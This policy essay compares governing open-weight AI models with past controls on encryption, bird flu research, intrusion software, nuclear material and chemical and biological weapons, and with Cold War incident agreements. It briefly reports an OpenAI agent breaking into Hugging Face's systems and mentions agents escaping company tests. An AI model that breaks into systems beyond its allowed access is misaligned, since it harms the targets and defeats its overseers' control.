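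Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Diao Daming of Renmin University in Beijing was more optimistic, telling Chinese state radio that a dialogue between the two leading AI powers could guide the rest of the world's efforts to govern AI (总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026)).

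#### Suspicion that safety protects the leaders

Many countries worry that safety rules would mostly protect the companies already ahead. Pakistan, a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. She also notes that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford the testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic propose.

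The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies sell closed models and would benefit if governments restricted free alternatives. A country that can't train its own frontier model would also have to trust foreign companies to set fair terms and keep their services available. China appeals to this concern when it offers its models to developing countries, though it too gains influence when they accept.

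Amodei and Altman both announced in September that they were slowing parts of their development, which is some sacrifice for their companies. The announcements are only limited evidence of good faith, because outsiders can't easily see how much the companies slowed down. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

The stronger reply is that even developers that benefit from openness have set limits on it. DeepSeek and MiniMax built their reputations partly by publishing weights, yet in December DeepSeek set conditions for withholding them and MiniMax kept some of M4's capabilities out of the public version. They would have little reason to do this if their American competitors had simply invented the danger. But Pakistan's objection also applies to MiniMax, because the approved institutions that can use the full model are all in China.

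## What happened when states tried to control dual-use knowledge that can be copied?

Three earlier government attempts to control dangerous information are similar enough to the case of open-weight models to be useful comparisons: US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, the dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012, and the controls on hacking tools that a group of states agreed to in 2013.

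### Encryption

Encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without the right key. Banks and online shops depend on it, but it also hides the messages of foreign armies and criminals from intelligence agencies. After the Second World War the United States treated encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, found that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to show the government what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread eventually.

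When university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal limits on publication. A committee set up to study the problem proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). The government then turned to export law to control products instead of papers. Diffie had helped invent one of the new methods, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.

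Many of the rules depended on the length of the key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days with an $83,000 computer, which could have tried every value in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 2,750 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

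The limits rose in stages, which Diffie and Landau describe up to the last one, a rule published in the Federal Register (2000).

| Date | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with approved methods and keys of up to 40 bits, under a faster procedure |
| December 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits, if the company promised to work on "key recovery", which lets officials read messages without the user's knowledge |
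| September 1998 | Keys of up to 56 bits, more freely |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to customers other than governments, usually after one review |
| October 2000 | The same products to governments too, in the European Union and eight other countries |

#### The PGP investigation

In June 1991 someone posted on the internet Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether the posting was an illegal export, while Zimmermann said he hadn't posted it. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). By then people around the world had copies of PGP. *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996) quotes press interviews in which the prosecutor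 warned that neither the law nor the policy had changed.

MIT Press had meanwhile printed PGP's source code, the program text that programmers write, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not object. In December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) stated explicitly that anyone could send a printed book of encryption code abroad, but that the same code on a disk needed a licence. The bureau reasoned that it controlled code because of what it did on a computer, not because of the ideas it contained.

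The same rule required officials to disregard whether foreigners could already get comparable products elsewhere. So they did not have to consider how much difference a refusal would make, which is the main question in today's debate about marginal risk.

#### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle in three forms: a paper, source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him that each was a munition and needed a licence. He sued, and the department then conceded that the paper didn't need one.

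In May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The First Amendment's protection of free speech therefore limited the government's power to demand a licence. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had to decide or refer a case to the president within 90 days, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

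The dissenting judge thought that code was mainly a tool, because most people who download encryption software want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in what its author was trying to express. The majority did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

The ruling never became a binding precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government then changed its rules and got the case dismissed as moot. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the controls.

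#### How the controls ended

Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), anyone could post public source code online without a review. They only had to email the bureau the web address, or send a copy of the code, by the time they posted it. People who later used or passed on the code didn't have to notify anyone. Knowingly supplying the code to countries such as Iran was still prohibited, but posting it on a public website did not count as doing so.

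By then the government was losing support at home and abroad. A bill to loosen the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives in 1999, and the administration announced its own changes before the full House could vote. Open-source programmers had also made the controls less effective, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it.

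European governments also influenced American controls on encryption. In 1998 the United States persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, to lift controls only on mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits. Each member still applied the rules at its own discretion. Diffie and Landau argue that European governments lost interest in American limits after reports that Echelon, an American-led interception network, might be spying on European companies. In June 2000 the EU dropped its controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States matched the change within weeks.

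#### What the controls delayed and what they cost

The National Research Council concluded that US export controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. The United States could do this mostly alone because American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies sold everyday software with encryption built in. But the controls did little to stop major powers, which made their own encryption. Few Americans used encryption either, which suggests that lack of interest explained part of the delay.

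Free encryption programs on the internet had less effect than their availability suggests. The council estimated that hundreds of thousands of people knew how to download one, but the programs were inconvenient and came with little support, so most companies preferred products from established vendors. The controls on ordinary commercial software therefore kept working for several years after the government lost control of PGP in 1991.

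The delay weakened Americans' security. Netscape offered a version of its web browser online with 40-bit keys and sold a much stronger one in shops, but most Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

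American companies also lost business. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. The German company Brokat took half of the European market for internet banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. The survey doesn't show how many of these products would have existed without the controls, and a lobby group that opposed the controls helped pay for it.

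### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

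In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended unanimously that neither journal publish the full paper. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the possible benefits for vaccines and monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk that someone would make a weapon. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments and give those details only to approved researchers. The journals waited, although *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication.

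In January 2012, 40 flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of research. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. It ended after the World Health Organization (WHO) and several governments issued safety guidance.

The WHO brought 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, to Geneva in February 2012. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they agreed to extend the pause and publish the full results later. *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* questions whether everyone agreed on full publication, because the WHO consensus points it cites include only a longer delay.

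On 30 March the NSABB reversed its recommendation. Revised manuscripts had persuaded most members that the viruses were less dangerous than they had thought, though six of the 18 who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. The board also changed its position because it "couldn't make redaction work", as board member Ken Berns put it in *One Study, Two Paths*. No international system existed for passing the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency would run one. For example, someone would have had to decide whether to trust a vaccine researcher in Indonesia and then send that researcher the full methods securely.

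#### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a legal power that the American board lacked. It treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal as an export of dual-use technology under EU law, and required a licence. Fouchier objected but applied for one, and the government granted it in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

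Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it hadn't needed a licence. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government and read the exemptions for basic research and public information narrowly. An appeals court annulled that decision in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it remained unsettled whether a European government can require a licence for a scientific paper.

Even if the Dutch government had refused, it could not have stopped Kawaoka from publishing a similar finding. The United States had paid for both studies, but its advisers could only make a request. The delay of about six months that followed depended on two research teams and two journals cooperating. If a third team had been ready to publish elsewhere, waiting would have achieved much less.

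The American government also began to intervene before research had produced a paper to withhold. On 29 March 2012, one day before the NSABB's reversal, the government issued a policy (listed in the National Academies' *Official Statements*) that required agencies to review risky biological research projects they were funding or considering.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for breaking into computers to its control list. Companies in Europe had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The group had 41 members, including the United States and Russia but not China or Israel. All members had to agree to any change to the list, and each then wrote it into its own law.

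The new controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate spyware, which the group called "intrusion software", and the technology needed to develop it. They did not cover the spyware itself. If they had, someone who travelled abroad with an infected phone might have been exporting it.

Security researchers objected that controls on this technology would also cover their ordinary work. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in an American company's software and, to prove that it is serious, sends the company a working attack and explains how it gets past the program's defences. A spyware company would need the same explanation, so the researcher might need an export licence to warn the company. The software would remain vulnerable while officials considered the application.

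The EU adopted the controls at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's rules.

The department shelved its proposal, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the controls. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. American rules based on the revised controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed to the original ones.

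These narrower controls are still in force. They can restrain a company that sells spyware openly, and in 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team. But they do not apply to software that is already public, so they would not cover ARTEX, the Chinese open-source hacking tool used against South Korean banks in 2026, even if China were a member.

### How weights compare

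The National Research Council warned in 1996 that a single copy of an encryption program taken abroad could be used to make unlimited perfect copies, and the same is true of a model's weights.

The main difference between encryption software and model weights is how hard they are to produce. Zimmermann wrote PGP alone, and Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages. A frontier model requires a large cluster of chips and a specialist team. In 1999 an agreement to restrict strong encryption would have had to cover companies in dozens of countries. An agreement on the strongest open-weight models would currently involve far fewer developers, most of them under the authority of one government. This makes control before publication more realistic for weights than it was for encryption.

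People can also use weights without the skill needed to make them. Someone who read the bird flu papers still needed a laboratory, the virus, ferrets and years of training to repeat the experiments. Snuffle could not encrypt anything as published, because Bernstein had left out a necessary part. But anyone with suitable hardware can run a model on standard software. Inconvenience limited the use of free encryption programs. Hosting companies remove that obstacle for models, because they can offer a new one to ordinary customers on the day of its release.

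This also makes weights harder to defend as speech in an American court. People can't read weights as they read source code. Weights are closer to object code, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected as speech. Printing the weights would not help much either, because a book with one character for each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion four-bit weights and 3,000 characters on a page would have more than 900 million pages. A publisher could reply that researchers study weights to understand how models work, but the dissenting judge argued that most people want code for what it does, and that argument applies even more strongly to a model.

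Restricted access is more practical for weights than it was for the bird flu papers, because a developer can let a hospital or a foreign researcher use a model through a monitored service without giving them the weights. The NSABB could not share the missing details without giving people a copy. A monitored service removes that obstacle, which was one of those that led the board to change its mind, though it doesn't settle who should get access.

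Exempting vulnerability reports made the Wassenaar controls workable, but a similar exemption would be much less useful for published weights. A government can exempt a vulnerability report because it has a particular sender, recipient and purpose. Once a model is published, security teams and ransomware gangs can both download it, so any exemption for defenders has to apply before publication, while the developer can still choose who gets the model.

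Most of these rules also stopped applying once information was published. The US government eventually required only an email about public source code, which could be sent as the code was posted, leaving no time for anyone to test it first. The Dutch licence is the closest precedent for holding back weights, because it applied to the manuscript before publication. China could gain a similar power over new models if its draft export controls apply to first publication.

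The failure of the encryption controls is a weaker argument against restricting open models than is often assumed, because delay can affect security differently in the two cases. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so every year of delay left ordinary users less secure. The controls were also partly meant to keep communications readable for intelligence agencies. Delaying the publication of a model that can build exploits can instead make people safer, by giving defenders time to fix flaws.

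The effect of any control would still depend on what competitors offer. American encryption rules became much less effective as foreign companies began to offer comparable products. Open-weight models now match closed models at hacking within months, so if a few companies withheld a model, another developer could soon publish an equally capable one.

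## How have rival states cooperated on the safety of dual-use technologies?

A limit on publishing weights would achieve little unless rival states, above all the United States and China, joined it. Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to warn each other of nuclear accidents and how their warships should behave at close range. They also joined treaties to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones.

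### Nuclear accidents and crises

#### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took about 12 hours to receive, decode and translate a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. A second, harsher message arrived before they finished their reply. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. Each would maintain the equipment on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step".

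The hotline carried typed messages rather than voices, and each side wrote in its own language, which left time for careful translation. Neither government wanted to reveal how its own cipher machines worked, so they encrypted the messages with machines made in Norway. Under the annex in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government prepared the keys for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. These arrangements let the two governments communicate secretly without learning anything about each other's codes.

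Operators tested the hotline every day, so either side would quickly notice if it stopped working. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged 20 messages. The United States used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*.

In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a similar link for computer security. Their emergency teams used it to exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other country and could be mistaken for an attack. This is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026. But a hotline can't make the other side cooperate. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, President Barack Obama used one in October 2016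 to warn Russia against disrupting the American election by hacking. By then, Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails.

#### Why Beijing often doesn't answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. China has seldom used them in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's calls for several days. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

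The 2008 agreement on a U.S.-China military hotline gives the country being called 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. On sensitive subjects, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen".

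*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) gives several reasons why China may be slow to use crisis lines. Chinese officials cannot speak for their government until the top leadership has settled its position, which can take days. Beijing also suspects that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. And Chinese strategists sometimes see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, which they would lose by offering quick reassurance.

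The defence line did work in autumn 2020, when China feared an American attack before the presidential election and General Mark Milley called to say that none was coming. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China is more willing to talk when it thinks American military action is close. They also discuss a proposal for a text-only line that would let officials confirm they had received a message without having to answer it.

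That would suit AI incidents. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved through the company's systems over a weekend, so a reply after 48 hours could come too late. A junior official who could acknowledge a warning and pass it to technical staff would be more useful than a minister who needed two days to prepare a statement.

#### The 1971 accidents agreement

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) next required the two Cold War governments to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each government also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

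Under the agreement, each country promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", and neither could inspect the other's. Radar and satellites could detect an unannounced missile launch, but an accident inside a bunker could stay secret. The governments accepted that limit because a country that hid an accident resembling the start of an attack would have endangered itself.

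This agreement described a reportable event much more clearly than the two governments' published texts on AI incidents. But it depended on every weapon having an owner who could take charge of it. Neither a developer nor its government can take charge of someone else's copy of a model.

#### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, aircraft flew dangerously close, and crews staged mock attacks. The navies negotiated rules in two rounds of talks. The rules required ships following the other side's vessels to keep a safe distance, and banned crews from simulating attacks, shining lights at the bridges of the other side's ships or dropping objects near those ships. The navies also agreed to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises, pass complaints through their attachés and meet every year, according to FAS.

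Neither side had to reduce its fleet or explain how its weapons worked. The navies also didn't need inspectors, because the crews of both ships would see a near-collision themselves.

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) relied heavily on its annual review meeting. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County*. Officials in Washington considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a legal adviser argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and the delegation went. The Americans protested about Afghanistan by skipping the lavish social programme.

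Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. The Americans had also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said there were far fewer incidents than in the 1960s and early 1970s. John Warner, who negotiated the agreement, later wrote much the same, according to Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). Both men had reason to praise the agreement, and better relations in the 1970s may explain some of the decline. But incidents were still well down in 1985, after years of renewed hostility, which suggests that the rules and reviews helped.

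The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement left some disputes unresolved. The Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the United States refused. The United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The agreement did not prevent all dangerous behaviour. In November 2017, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies still held their annual consultations in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

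The United States and China have held their own maritime safety talks since 1998, but these have been less reliable. The South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* reports that meetings had been cancelled more than once when relations were strained, which is when crews most need them. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" about AI.

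#### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because he worried that allied soldiers or a rogue officer might use the weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so the United States had reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. American experts also discussed the idea with Soviet experts but did not share their designs.

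The Soviet Union later built its own locks. The American hints may have helped, though Soviet leaders already kept tight control of their warheads and might have built locks anyway.

In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with such locks, and it declined. By then the best American locks were built deep into the weapon, and explaining them could have revealed how the warhead worked. Describing a general principle, as McNaughton had done, carried much less risk.

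Even a pure safety device can strengthen a rival. A general who knows that nobody can fire a missile without permission may move it closer to the front or keep it ready for use. Similarly, an army that learned to stop its AI agents from disobeying might trust them with more of the fighting. The case for sharing a safety method is strongest when an accident would hurt both countries and the method adds little to what the rival could do on purpose.

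RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and suggests that the United States might avoid technical cooperation and instead share procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents. This is sensible for an agent's internal controls, but too cautious for some open-weight safeguards. A developer can explain how to filter weapons-related biology out of training data without sharing the removed documents, and researchers have already published such methods. Hacking tests need more care, because a rival could use the test problems to train a model to hack better.

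RAND also argues that experts who already know each other find it easier to cooperate later. The US and Chinese governments jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, but experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces such contacts to the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States led in every part of the field and China was eager to learn. The two countries are much more evenly matched in AI, so each has more to fear from helping the other but also more to learn.

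### Civil nuclear technology

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that nuclear states share the technology for peaceful uses under international supervision. This became the Atoms for Peace programme, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Countries that wanted reactors would get help if they accepted limits on how they used them.

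#### India's 1974 test

Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for "peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana). But the deal predated the IAEA's inspection system, and no international inspector tracked the fuel.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The CIRUS reactor had made most of the plutonium for it, according to the Nuclear Museum. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. Abraham and Ramana point out that exploding a "peaceful" device takes the same technical steps as exploding a weapon. According to NTI's *India Nuclear Overview*, many countries thought India had broken its agreements.

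Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India over the next two years, but it couldn't take back the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010. India's promise had much the same weakness as a model licence that forbids military use. It depended on the user's intentions, which the supplier couldn't check, and the supplier had little power to respond if India broke it.

#### Access in exchange for inspection

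The main nuclear exporters responded by agreeing on common terms of sale. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. Their meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. China joined in 2004. Members agree not to sell nuclear equipment to most other countries unless the buyer accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. This keeps suppliers from competing for customers by requiring less inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on this despite the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

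American agreements also require the buyer to protect the material from theft and to get American consent before enriching, reprocessing or passing it on, according to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*.

A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare its records with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If a country declares 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors find 90, it has to explain the difference.

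This approach works best for material that a country has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had never shown them. Governments then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

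The exchange was also unequal, because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members agreed not to build any. Indian officials called this "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan made a similar complaint in 2026, that AI safety could become a way to deny countries technology. The nuclear bargain lasted partly because most countries that accepted inspection got something in return, including reactors, fuel and some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb.

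### Biological and chemical weapons

States wrote one treaty banning biological weapons and another banning chemical ones, and only the second has inspectors.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Ban | Making and keeping germs or toxins as weapons | Making, keeping and using chemicals as weapons |
| Declarations | None in the treaty itself; members later agreed to exchange some information each year | Stocks, weapons plants and many industrial chemicals |
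| Routine inspection | None | Yes, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| If one member suspects another | It can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council | It can also demand an inspection at short notice |

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Tens of thousands of people worked in its secret weapons programme, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

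Western governments were suspicious, but they had no right to visit, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation in the Security Council. The West learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

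Inspections would have made the programme harder to hide, though perhaps not impossible, because vaccine makers and weapons makers use similar equipment and a laboratory can grow a large stock from one small vial. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the biological treaty, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

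The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can protect commercial secrets. A company may cover sensitive equipment or limit where inspectors go, provided it finds another way to answer their questions. Chemical companies helped work out these rules and let negotiators test them at company plants. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, destroyed them under inspection. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total.

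Syria shows the limits of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found strong evidence that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks, but they had no power to stop them. Syria had not declared everything, and chlorine has so many ordinary uses that no country could ban it.

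### Scientists and companies

#### Pugwash

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments, though many also advised those governments. The meetings continued for decades, and the Pugwash Conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

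Unofficial talks between scientists were often most useful on technical questions. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic recording stations that would reduce the need for foreign inspectors, and Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. This narrowed the dispute, but the governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and in 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground.

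Unofficial contacts between the United States and China still matter. Freeman and McFarland report that private channels conveyed China's fears of an American attack to the Pentagon in 2020, which helped lead to Milley's call. The International Dialogues on AI Safety now serve a similar purpose. They could design a check on AI that both governments might accept, as the Pugwash scientists tried to do for detecting nuclear tests.

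#### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send them. This is convenient for medical research but could also help someone assemble a virus. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Chinese, American and European companies have joined, so competitors in rival countries follow the same procedure without a treaty.

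Companies outside the group don't have to screen orders, and those inside it pay for screening that wins them no customers. Screening also doesn't always work. In a test described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The researchers used simple tricks, which casts doubt on whether the system could stop an expert.

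Companies that host open-weight models could copy this arrangement and warn each other about banned customers, so that a customer refused in California couldn't go to a competitor in Singapore. But anyone with enough chips could run a model without a host, just as someone with a laboratory machine that prints DNA can make it without a supplier.

#### The Tianjin guidelines

Chinese and American institutions have also written rules of conduct together. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. These set out ten principles for scientists and their institutions, on topics such as training, managing risky research and taking care in publishing results. The guidelines grew out of an earlier Chinese proposal for a code of conduct under the biological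 treaty, and the science academies endorsed them. The treaty's members discussed them at their 2022 review but did not reach the consensus needed to endorse them.

The two sides were able to do this amid bitter argument over the origins of Covid-19, partly because the guidelines are voluntary and general. No one inspects laboratories for compliance, and the guidelines don't specify which results a scientist should withhold. For AI, a similar text could establish that developers should consider foreign victims before publishing weights, but it would not settle whether Moonshot should publish a particular model.

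### How far do these precedents apply to open weights?

Some scholars think the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is misleading. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, because it has uses throughout the economy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a policy for AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and that restricting models to a few companies creates new points of failure. They favour defences that work regardless of who has the models.

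Their objection is a strong argument against copying the nuclear inspection system. An inspector can find that 10 kilograms of plutonium are missing from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to find. Training does leave physical traces, such as chips and power use, but inspectors can't tell from these whether the developer plans to publish the weights later.

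The suppliers' bargain is also hard to repeat after a model's weights are released. A country that breaks its promises may lose its supply of reactor fuel and parts, but a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Before release, suppliers can still offer benefits such as chips or early access to closed models.

The objection is weaker against the accident agreements, because the hotline and the naval rules did not depend on keeping weapons scarce. They needed two governments that feared the same accident and people who kept meeting when relations were bad. But like the 2026 incident channel, such agreements are better suited to dealing with agents that escape from a company's tests than with private copies of a published model.

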